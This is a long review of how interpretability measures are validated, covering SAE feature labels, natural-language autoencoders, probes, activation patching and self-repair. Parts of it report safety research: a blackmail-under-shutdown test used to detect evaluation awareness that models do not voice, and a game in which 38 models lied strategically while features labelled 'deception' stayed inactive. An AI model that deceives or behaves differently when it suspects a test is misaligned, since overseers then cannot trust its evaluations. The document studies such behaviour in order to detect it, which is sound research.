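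The comparison depends on the methods being independent. If the researchers had trained their probes on labels from the NLA text, the probes might have learned to detect dramatic prose too, and the comparison would not have exposed the false finding. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, which marks 65 years of the method, reports that modern versions often fail to converge on a solution and that researchers still disagree about which statistical model to use.

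Campbell and Fiske knowingly departed from Bridgman's rule that each set of operations defines its own concept. They did so because a researcher with only one method can't tell how much of a score comes from the property and how much from the method.

### A real cause or a useful summary

If several independent tests of evaluation awareness agree, one state inside the network may be producing all the results. The results may also only tend to occur together, in which case "evaluation awareness" is a convenient name for the pattern.

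Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) argue in *The Concept of Validity* that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the test results. Correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. They also argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that the statistical models psychologists use to infer a hidden variable from several tests only make sense if the variable is real. They warn that a variable that explains differences between people need not be a cause at work within each person. Likewise, a measure might rank a thousand transcripts well without showing what happened inside the language model in any one of them.

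*Operationism again*, a reply to a defence of Bridgman, argues that we can't speak of measuring the same thing twice unless the concept is somehow separate from the measurements. This doesn't show that there is a hidden cause, because the separate thing could be a pattern. The reply also concedes that philosophers still disagree about what "separate" means here.

In interpretability, the realist demand is the condition that explanations refer to real entities in the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such explanations "ontic" and contrast them with "epistemic" ones, which may help people predict what a model will do by using idealisations that correspond to nothing inside it. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists also had to posit before they could find them. They also adapt three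 conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent a property:

- **Information:** the pattern correlates with the property, so a probe can read the property from it.
- **Use:** removing the information makes the model worse at its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong makes the model more likely to mistake its input for something with that property.

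The language swap in Claude Sonnet 4.5 meets the last condition for one task, because after the swap the model named a French author for a Spanish passage. Psychologists can rarely run such an experiment, so interpretability researchers are better able to check a realist claim.

Cronbach and Meehl also allowed for the more modest version. Psychologists often use factor analysis to reduce scores on many tests to a few underlying factors. Someone who calls those factors real dimensions of personality takes on a substantial burden of proof. One can instead treat them as a convenient frame of reference and prefer the factors that support the most inferences, though which factors those are depends partly on taste.

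Even a construct that only summarizes test results can be wrong, because it implies something about tests that nobody has run. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, a researcher finds that scores on tests of vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and similarities all correlate, and concludes that intelligence is skill with words. The researcher then finds that scores on a wooden-block puzzle with mimed instructions also correlate with them, and has to revise the construct, whether or not it names a real cause.

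For most SAE features, the evidence supports only the modest version, since another SAE trained on the same network may have no matching unit. Evaluation awareness is a better candidate for a real cause because suppressing one direction changed the model's behavior, but several different internal states could have produced that change. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves note that researchers can accept the same data and statistics and still disagree about what a test measures, because they start from different theories.

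### Three ways to shift an unobservable belief

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked whether NLAs can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't voice, so they had to validate a measure of something unobservable. One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will resort to blackmail when it learns that an engineer is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test, but the NLA text described "a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Nobody could check this description against what the model believed.

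The researchers therefore changed things that should make the model more or less likely to believe it was in a test, and checked whether their measure rose or fell as expected. For each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses, leaving out tool calls, and generated NLA text for each token. A grader model then judged whether each text showed awareness of a test. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as aware. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

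They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities, with transcripts from real use. The measure flagged 2 of 50 coding transcripts from real use (4%), which they took as a rough noise floor. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced awareness of being evaluated. The model voiced this awareness in more than 5% of transcripts only on the blackmail test.

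They built a steering direction from the difference between a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched prompt that didn't say this. On all six evaluations they tried, adding the direction raised the measure and subtracting it lowered the measure.

Claude rewrote the user prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like ordinary use. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound and wanted help identifying it. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

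These results are good convergent evidence. The measure didn't need to separate evaluations from real use perfectly. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a scale of attitudes to the church that psychologists validated by comparing church members with people who did not attend. The two groups' scores should differ but overlap, because attendance isn't the same as attitude. Similarly, a model can fail to recognize a test or mistake real use for one, so a measure that sorted every transcript correctly would probably be detecting something other than the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

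The discriminant evidence is weaker. The measure gave low scores to real conversations that Anthropic had flagged as harmful or as attempted jailbreaks, which is reassuring because these can resemble alignment tests. But both of the coding transcripts it wrongly flagged were about designing evaluations, so it sometimes responds to the topic of a conversation rather than the model's view of its own situation. It also counted the phrase "a complex GPQA-style question" as awareness, although a model could recognise the style of GPQA, a well-known set of difficult science questions, without believing that anyone was testing it.

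Rewriting the prompts doesn't separate these possibilities, because it removes the exam format along with the signs of a test. Prompts from real users who paste in exam questions would make a better comparison. Steering has a different weakness, because the researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the NLA reads. The NLA may therefore have been describing what they had added. This would show that the measure responds to a representation of testing, which matters, but not that the representation is a belief.

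### How 50 chances to be wrong add up

The count of 10 out of 16 depends on the rule that one flagged text in 50 is enough to flag a transcript. If the measure wrongly flags each text with probability p, and the errors are independent, it wrongly flags a share 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰ of transcripts. With an error rate of 0.1% per text, that share is about 5%, so the measure would roughly reach the 5% line even if there were no awareness to detect.

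The result also changes with the number of tokens:

| Error rate per text | 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |

The errors probably aren't independent. NLA texts from one transcript tend to repeat the same themes, which concentrates the errors in fewer transcripts. On the other hand, the error rate may be higher on evaluations than on coding work, because exam-like text gives the NLA more occasions to mention a benchmark.

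The noise floor is uncertain too. With 2 flagged transcripts out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation that scores only slightly above 5% isn't clearly different from ordinary use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge the 50-token rule is arbitrary and don't claim the measure is calibrated. A score of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested, or that 20% of the time it believes it is being tested. They recommend using the scores only to compare evaluations or conditions, which makes sense as long as the rule and the kind of text stay the same.

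On the blackmail test, the measure found less awareness than the model voiced. A measure of unvoiced awareness should at least detect awareness that the model voices, so this was a failed prediction. The researchers' main explanation is that they sampled too few tokens. If a model mentions its suspicion in 30 tokens of a 3,000-token response, a random sample of 50 tokens has about a 39% chance of including any of those 30.

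But the researchers also found that the NLA text for tokens right next to the voiced suspicion didn't mention it. More sampling wouldn't fix that. They left open whether the NLA misses awareness that is there or the model represents its suspicion only briefly, while writing it down. If the second explanation is right, it was a mistake to assume that a belief stays readable throughout a response.

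A second method could help answer that question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that it might also work to use probes or to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation. They prefer NLAs to the follow-up question because a model that rereads the whole transcript may notice clues it missed while responding, and because a deceptive model might lie. An NLA doesn't reread the transcript or depend in the same way on the model's honesty, so the two methods should make different mistakes. If their scores rose and fell together across the 16 evaluations, it would be much harder to attribute the result to the NLA's prose or to the 50-token rule.

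## Does a label single out one feature?

Before researchers can compare an SAE feature with a probe or an NLA, they have to find the feature, usually by searching a list of labels. If a search for "legal language" returns eight features, a claim that the model uses its legal-language feature could be about any of them.

McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls this problem descriptive collision. Two features collide if they have exactly the same label. This is the reverse of polysemanticity because several units share one description, which may be true of all of them.

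### How often people reuse a label

McCann looked at labels that researchers had written by hand for 722 features of two small language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. The 722 features had only 235 different labels; 82.1% of them shared their label with at least one other feature, and 40.3% shared it with at least nine others. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

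One can also measure how much a label narrows down the choice. Picking one feature out of N takes log₂ N bits of information, which is 9.5 bits for 722 features. If n features share the label a, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to choose between them. On average, the labels therefore supply

I = log₂ N − Σₐ (n/N) · log₂ n

bits. Here I is 6.65, so 2.85 bits are missing. That is as much uncertainty as choosing between about seven equally likely features.

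Someone who knows the layer as well as the label can rule out many candidates, but not always enough to leave only one. Ten features at the same place in one model had the label "she". Some features share a label because most labels are short, with 73% having three words or fewer. The people who wrote the labels sometimes knew more than they put in them. Their notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, scientific contexts and multiple languages.

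The 82.1% figure may not carry over to other collections. Nearly all of the most common labels concern grammatical number or gender, and a collection with so few subjects will contain more duplicates than a random sample of the same size. On the other hand, a full dictionary has far more features to label with the same short phrases, which could also produce duplicates. The paper's counts for the two models, 470 and 277, also don't add up to 722, even after removing the one duplicate it mentions.

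### Eight features called "legal language"

Suppose eight features of one SAE respond to different kinds of legal text, such as leases, wills, patents and court rulings, and a labelling program calls all of them "legal language". In detection scoring, a judge tests the lease feature's label on 50 activating passages and 50 random inactive ones. It accepts 45 of the leases and 5 inactive passages that are other kinds of legal text. The judge classifies 90 of the 100 passages correctly, so the label scores 0.9. The same label also scores 0.9 for each of the other seven features.

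Although all eight scores are 0.9, someone who hears that "the legal language feature" was active has only a one-in-eight chance of guessing which feature it was. The only sign of this ambiguity is the 5 inactive passages that the judge accepted, and they lower the label's score only slightly because random text contains few legal documents.

McCann proves that if two features have the same label and activate on exactly the same test passages, any score that depends only on the label and those activations will be equal for both. The proof is simple, but real features are unlikely to satisfy its assumption. The broader problem is that each feature is scored without information about the others, so on the same 100 passages, the lease feature's label would score 0.9 whether it was the only feature labeled "legal language" or one of a hundred.

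McCann's proposed discrimination score brings the other features in. For a feature f with label E, it takes the k features whose activating passages overlap most with those of f. For each of these neighbours g, it draws one passage t⁺ that activates f but not g, and another, t⁻, that activates g but not f. A judge J uses the label to estimate how likely each passage is to activate f. The score is the proportion of pairs in which t⁺ gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

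S(f) = (1/k) · Σ_g P[ J(t⁺, E) > J(t⁻, E) ]

Suppose the lease feature is tested with the other seven legal features as neighbours. Given the label "legal language", the judge might estimate 0.95 for a lease and 0.94 for a will, or the reverse, so it ranks the lease first only about half the time. The discrimination score is then about 0.5, although the ordinary score was 0.9. Given the label "leases and tenancy agreements", the judge might estimate 0.97 for the lease and 0.10 for the will, and the discrimination score would approach 1.

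With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, this takes roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary scoring. McCann also suggests an alternative that takes little compute, which is to divide the ordinary score by the number of features that share the label. Each of the eight legal features would then score 0.9/8, or about 0.11. But simply renaming the features "legal language 1" to "legal language 8" would bring every score back to 0.9 without adding any information.

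The discrimination score can also miss relevant comparisons. If the lease and will features never activate on the same passage, the rule for choosing neighbours could leave each out of the other's comparison. Choosing neighbours by their labels as well would fix this. The score is a sensible proposal, but McCann did not try it on real features.

### Good scores for random networks

A label can also score well when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Some copies kept the learned embeddings, which turn each token into numbers, while others had random embeddings too. As a control, the researchers fed a trained model new random numbers in place of a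 token each time it appeared.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE. It then used each label to judge whether the highlighted words in a passage activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for smaller models.

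Many of the labels for the random networks were probably accurate. The networks' features tended to respond to a single word or part of a word, such as "papers" or "trainers", and a label that names the word predicts the activations well. Other labels were vague enough to fit almost anything. One feature responded to the letters "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov", but its label began "Common nouns, proper nouns, or adjectives found in various contexts".

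Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different tokens activated each feature. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Some of these broad features still had labels that scored well. So training changes the features, but an average label score can fail to show it.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They made three versions:

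- one with fixed random directions in its dictionary;
- one whose directions could move only a limited distance from their random starting points;
- one with fixed random weights in its encoder.

GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE, and a separate copy ran detection scoring on 100 passages for each feature. The reported scores were 0.87 for the randomised baselines and 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. The baselines also scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained SAEs, on a test of editing facts, where the aim is, for example, to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. A successful intervention therefore doesn't show that the SAE has found the network's own directions, which is as much a problem for people who define features by tests as for people who rely on labels.

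The label result is weaker than it looks, however. The version that came closest to ordinary SAEs let its directions move, and this "limited" movement left room for a good deal of learning. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, so it could be 0.8 of the starting direction plus 0.6 of a learned one at right angles to it. The encoder could also learn when each feature should activate, which is what the labels describe. When the researchers fixed the encoder at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. The experiment is better evidence that a high score doesn't prove a dictionary is correct than that labels fail to describe when features activate. Korznikov and colleagues present it as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

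### Features labelled "deception"

Safety auditors mainly need to know whether searching for a worrying label finds the feature they need. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested 38 models in a game where the model secretly led one faction and would win if the other players elected it president. The instructions told the model to play ruthlessly to win, and the other players asked it directly which side it was on. Every model lied at least once.

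The researchers then searched the published labels for Google's Gemma 2 for terms such as "deception" and "manipulation". A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" was inactive in most cases where the model falsely claimed to belong to the other side, although an auditor would expect it to be active. Features labelled "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were also inactive in most of these lies. A feature for secrecy was reliably active. In Llama 3.3 70B, turning down individual features with deception labels did not stop the model from lying, although turning down a feature for bananas kept bananas out of its text.

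This pilot study ran few trials for most models and gives no activation rates for the features, so it can't show how often such labels fail. One plausible explanation is that the labels came from passages about deception, such as reports of fraud, while "I am a Liberal" is not about deception even when it is a lie. "Deception" could then accurately label both a feature that responds to the topic and a different feature that is active when the model lies. An auditor who found only the topic feature could approve a model that was lying.

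### Labels written against counterexamples

Supporters of verbal explanation can reply that careless labelling is at fault. If a labelling program is given only leases, "leases" and "legal language" both fit, and it has no basis for choosing between them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) therefore includes ten activating and ten non-activating texts in its labelling prompt, and requests the most specific property that only the activating ones have. If the non-activating texts include a will, "legal language" no longer fits.

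Random non-activating texts seldom include a legal will, so hard negatives, which resemble the activating texts, work better. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) searches for them by similarity to the activating sentences and refines explanations over several rounds. *SAGE* (2025) uses an AI agent that proposes several explanations of a feature, tests them and revises them based on the results.

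The right counterexamples depend on the claim being tested. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature for a grammatical distinction should keep tracking it when the vocabulary changes, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. Comparing texts that contain reasoning with texts that don't may also be too crude a test. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026) argues that an SAE feature can respond to wording that regularly accompanies reasoning and miss the rest of the reasoning.

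*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests to train the model that writes the labels. The model proposes several labels for a feature, a second model writes passages to fit each one, and the researchers measure how strongly the passages activate the feature. Training then favours the label whose passages activated the feature most strongly over a plausible alternative that did clearly worse. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had a label about web development, but a passage written to fit it did not activate the feature at all. The new label named the programming language Dart, and its passage activated the feature strongly.

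He and colleagues also compared the labels of 2,000 features in Llama 3.1 8B, using a measure that rises when features with dissimilar directions get labels with similar meanings. The measure was 15.9% for Neuronpedia's default labels, 6.7% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7% for their own. These percentages aren't comparable with McCann's 82.1%, which counts identical labels. But the drop from 15.9% to 3.7% shows that much of the overlap comes from the labeling method rather than an unavoidable limit of short descriptions.

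The training scores a label by the strongest activation that any of its passages produces, so a label can score well even if it is narrower than the feature. For example, one of the new labels describes film titles containing the word "Hates", and a passage listing three such titles activated the feature. A feature that responds to "Hates" anywhere would also have activated on that passage. Ruling out this possibility would require testing the word outside film titles.

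Supporters can also defend shared labels. If a large SAE splits one broad legal feature into eight, "legal language" correctly describes what the eight have in common, and a researcher who wants to know whether a model is processing legal text should watch all of them. McCann accepts that some collisions are harmless, for instance when a network represents the same concept in several layers. The shared label becomes a problem when a researcher suppresses one of the eight and sees no change, because the other seven may have compensated. The researcher then has to specify which feature they suppressed.

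Much of the case for tests holds even if both replies are right. The better labelling methods use a feature's activations to choose between wordings that would all sound right to a reader. To specify one feature in a family, a researcher has to give its number in a particular SAE or describe a test that only that feature passes.

A test doesn't automatically single out one feature either, since several units might pass the 100-passage test for feature 4,117. But a researcher can run the test on every unit in the dictionary and add passages until only one passes. The researcher would still need words to choose those passages, because they have to think of a distinction, such as the one between leases and wills, before testing for it.

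## Does passing a test show what a feature means?

A feature can pass a test for a reason unrelated to the property the researcher had in mind. In several experiments, an interpretation predicted the right result, but further work showed that the obvious reading of that result was wrong.

### False descriptions that rebuild the activation

An NLA scores well on its own test when the reconstructor can rebuild an activation from the verbalizer's text. Dingeto notes that this score is the main criterion users apply, but as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warned, the text can score well without being true. In 2026 a group of researchers tested how inaccurate the text can be when the score is good. They used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and changed only the descriptions that Claude writes for the warm start.

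Two of the changes added irrelevant material. In one, every description ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", in imitation of the Roman senator Cato. The verbalizer reliably repeated the sentence after the warm start, but the sentence disappeared within the first 100 of about 780 steps of reinforcement learning. In the other, Claude worked a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance by comparing a list to the city's merchant networks. After 100 steps, 9% of the NLA's texts still mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. By the end, 2 texts in 1,000 mentioned it, and neither expressed affection for it. The researchers attribute this to the text's 150-token limit, since a phrase that doesn't help the reconstructor takes up space needed for useful information.

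A false statement can still help the reconstructor if it varies with the activation. For another NLA, the researchers told Claude to write only falsehoods related to each passage. Given an advertisement for a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages in the 14th century. The researchers then ran this NLA and a normal one on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split their texts into claims and scored each one from 0 to 1 for whether it was true of the passage. The researchers call claims that are true of the passage "plausible" rather than "true", because nobody knows what would be true of the model's computation.

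| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

At the end, the two NLAs reconstructed almost equally well, but one produced about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. The normal NLA's claims also became less plausible as its reconstructions improved.

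The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true details may account for most of the reconstructor's success. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. For example, it wrote that "wheat", the last word of the workshop passage, closed a digression about medieval Japanese pottery. A judge can mark that claim false even though it contains a word that helps the reconstructor. Earlier work found that the final paragraph of an NLA text, which describes the last token, matters far more than the others, and an NLA trained only on such paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

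The other explanation is that the falsehoods follow a pattern. If Claude tells one kind of falsehood about crafts and another about sport, the reconstructor can learn to infer the subject from the kind of falsehood. The text would then work as a code, and its ordinary meaning would matter much less. Similarly, a model trained on numbers generated by another model can pick up that model's favourite animal. Changing only the quoted last word in finished texts would help distinguish the two explanations.

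The experiment used one small, dated model and a fifth of the documents Anthropic used, so the 0.7% figure may not apply to larger models. Anthropic's NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes, 28% about names and 24% about details were plausible. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so the higher score again didn't go with truer text.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. For example, one text might imply that a number in the activation is equally likely to be −1 or +1, while another implies a bell curve around 0 with the same variance. The best guess is 0 in both cases, with an average squared error of 1, so both texts get the same score even though they carry different information. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, models the distribution of activations that fit a text and rewards the verbalizer for texts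 that make the true activation likely. On Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, this kept the texts as useful while slowing the growth of unsupported claims.

### A swap that opens an unused route

Interventions can mislead in a similar way. Suppose an activation is h = (a, b) and the network outputs b. In normal use b is always 0, so the output is 0 whatever the value of a. A researcher suspects that the direction v = (1, 1)/√2 carries some property, and copies the amount of v from a run with activation (1, 0) into a run with activation (−1, 0). Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the formula for this kind of swap, which they call activation patching:

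h_new = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Here v·h_A = 1/√2 and v·h_B = −1/√2, so the difference is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1). The new activation is (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1), and the output changes from 0 to 1.

The network does not read the property from v, although it appears to. The direction v combines a, which differs between inputs but never affects the output, with b, which affects the output but never varied until the researcher changed it. Copying only a would give (1, 0) and an output of 0, and copying only b would change nothing. Makelov and colleagues call the a part of v disconnected and the b part dormant.

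Their own example passes a stricter test. A network turns an input x into (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Copying the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 5. Copying the third number, which normally carries x to the output, also gives 5. Either copy reproduces the first run's output for every pair of inputs, which is the standard that Geiger and colleagues set for the adder.

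Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model reads that Mary and John went to a shop, and has to complete "John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. Between them lies an MLP layer, a block of neurons that seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues searched this block for a direction that would make the model act as if the names had changed places. They did the same for the main activation after layer 8, which later layers read. Their measure is how far a swap reduces the model's preference for the correct name:

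| What they swapped | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% |
| Direction in the main activation | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% |

A figure above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average, and a negative figure means that it became more confident of the right name. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on a part that the rest of the network ignores. Such a part can easily exist because the layer compresses 3,072 numbers into 768 and so ignores at least 2,304 dimensions. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

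In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, object to the word "illusion" because they regard these directions as facts about how networks respond. They also point out that swapping the MLP direction changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. Makelov and colleagues prefer their graded measure because several components often share a signal, and three components with effects of this size would together change the answer.

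Wu and colleagues are right that 4.2% would fool few careful researchers. But Makelov and colleagues also found MLP directions in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, that changed its answers to factual prompts, for example by making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of these directions, and swapping the whole layer had almost no effect. A researcher could easily have mistaken such a direction for the place where the model stores the fact.

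Wu and colleagues also argue that the check is faulty because it rejects the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. By their calculation, removing the disconnected part lowers the output from 5 to 1.8. They get 1.8 because they leave the remaining direction shorter than length 1. The swap formula requires length 1, which makes the output 5 again. However, the misleading direction then also gives 5, so the check can't distinguish the two directions in this network. It works for the two-number example, where only the b direction remains and copying it changes nothing.

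### When a backup hides a feature's role

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that a model wasn't using something because removing it changed the output little. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with that layer's output from unrelated prompts. In some cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less.

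In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score, so removing a layer that had contributed 10 points would lower the answer's score by only about 3. The model had these backups even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

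Perhaps 30% of the repair happened without another component taking over. A language model rescales its final activation before choosing a token, and removing a head tends to make that activation smaller. The rescaling then enlarges whatever is left, including the support for the correct token. So a small drop also doesn't show that the model has a second copy of the feature.

Later layers can offset earlier ones even when nothing has been removed. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added, and reverses more when that layer added more. Suppose a feature adds 1.0 to an activation and the next layer subtracts 0.4. Removing the feature also removes the correction, so the activation changes by only 0.6. The researchers suggest that these corrections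 help explain why steering often requires turning a feature up to extreme values.

A researcher can reduce the problem by holding later layers at their original values while removing the feature. This measures the feature's direct effect on the output but misses any effect it has through those layers. The researcher can also remove the backups, but a model that has lost enough components will fail at almost any task. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that researchers should call a feature necessary or sufficient only relative to the interventions and contexts they have tested.

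### Fitting any algorithm to any network

A swap test for an algorithm also depends on how the researcher translates activations into the algorithm's quantities. In the experiment on how GPT-2 adds three numbers, the translation was a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what follows if researchers may use any reversible translation, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task then matches any network that meets these conditions:

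- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the proof works because each input produces a distinct activation. A complicated enough translation can identify both inputs in a swap, compute the algorithm's answer, and output an activation that makes the network give that answer, so the match comes from the translation. For a network that adds three digits, x, y and z, the test could confirm that it adds x and y first using one such translation, or that it adds y and z first using another.

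In practice, a network could pass the test without being able to solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia language models against an algorithm that checks the order of the names in sentences like the one about Mary and John. A flexible translation reached nearly 100% accuracy on swaps in a model with 410 million random weights. During training, that model began to solve the task only after about 3,000 steps.

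These scores depended on familiar names. The flexible translation did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, apparently because it had learned something about particular names rather than a general way of reading their order. With linear translations, such as rotations, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability. This makes linear translations look more trustworthy, but Sutter and colleagues admit that they can't justify this intuition formally. A linear translation also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it may have been doing part of the task.

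*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear translations can join causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the quantity a researcher is looking for. More flexible translations raise this risk. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject could appear to control whether its verb was singular or plural. But researchers who allow only linear translations can miss quantities that the network stores non-linearly.

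One can also require each quantity to have its own separate part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this is an extra requirement because an algorithm and a network can agree under every matching intervention even when there is no answer to where the network represents each quantity.

### What guides the choice of the next test

Someone who defines features by tests can reply that these definitions included too few tests. A direction should count as representing the order of the names only if the swap still works without the disconnected part, the translation is linear, and the result holds for new names. NLA text should have to contain true claims as well as allow a good reconstruction. Bazzani and Mossing add tests of this kind, including one that checks whether NLA text reveals that a misleading hint influenced the model's answer. This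 is a good reply, because researchers discovered all these errors by running another test and wouldn't have found them by reading the labels more carefully.

But the reply gives no reason to add these tests rather than others. If a successful swap had defined "represents the order of the names", the MLP direction would have represented it by definition, which is Gillies's objection again. Under that definition, swapping the whole layer would have tested a different concept. Makelov and colleagues instead took the result of the whole-layer swap as a reason to distrust the first result, because they were looking for what the network uses when nobody intervenes.

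They concede that a true mechanistic explanation is hard to define. They argue partly from two general expectations: that misleading directions should exist whatever the layer has learned, and that strong features that almost exactly cancel each other are probably rare. Both come from a theory of how networks work, and neither follows from the definition of a successful swap.

A defender of tests can instead say that the choice of test depends on the researcher's purpose. Someone who only wants the model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome can use any swap that achieves this. To predict the model's answers about unfamiliar people, a researcher should test with new names. This is a better answer because it gives a reason for choosing a test without assuming that the feature has a meaning beyond the tests. It works as long as researchers can eventually check whether they achieved their purpose.

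When researchers can't test a feature in the situation they care about, for example because nobody can stage it, they have to judge which results are likely to carry over. To do that, they need some idea of what the feature is, even if later results change it. Putting that idea into words doesn't always make it clear enough. Makelov and Wu could disagree about whether the experiment had found anything while looking at the same 4.2%, and another swap won't settle this unless they first agree on what counts as a network using a direction.

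## When tests disagree, is there one concept or several?

Two tests of the same property sometimes give different results. One test may be faulty, or the two may measure different things that share a name. Under Bridgman's rule, each set of operations defines its own concept, so tests that use different operations can't disagree. A surveyor's rod and an astronomer's spectrum, for example, measure different quantities, even though both are called length.

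### Hempel's objection

Carl Hempel objected to treating each test as defining a separate concept. In a 1966 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he warned that concepts of length, temperature and everything else in science would multiply until they were unmanageable in practice and "theoretically endless".

If physicists have four ways to measure each of pressure, volume and temperature, Bridgman's rule turns one gas law relating them into 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 laws, each of which needs its own evidence. The number of laws has no clear limit, because any change in the details of a procedure might make it a new operation. Bridgman wondered whether, when measuring the length of a moving streetcar, it matters if one jumps on from behind or lets it pick one up in front.

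Hempel thought science aims for a simple, unified account of what happens. He pictured concepts as knots in a net and laws as the threads between them. As scientists discover more laws, they may need to change the operations that first defined a concept, as when people came to trust thermometers over touch. A strict operationalist has to say that the new operations define a different concept.

Bridgman let two procedures share a name if their results agree wherever both apply. But he called this only a "practical justification for retaining the same name", because two different quantities can agree over a limited range. For example, the two ways of measuring a moving streetcar agree at ordinary speeds.

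### Starting with several concepts

The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's article, defends starting as Bridgman did, with a separate concept for each method. The methods may all measure the same aspect of reality, but Chang regards that as "something to be demonstrated, not to be assumed at the outset".

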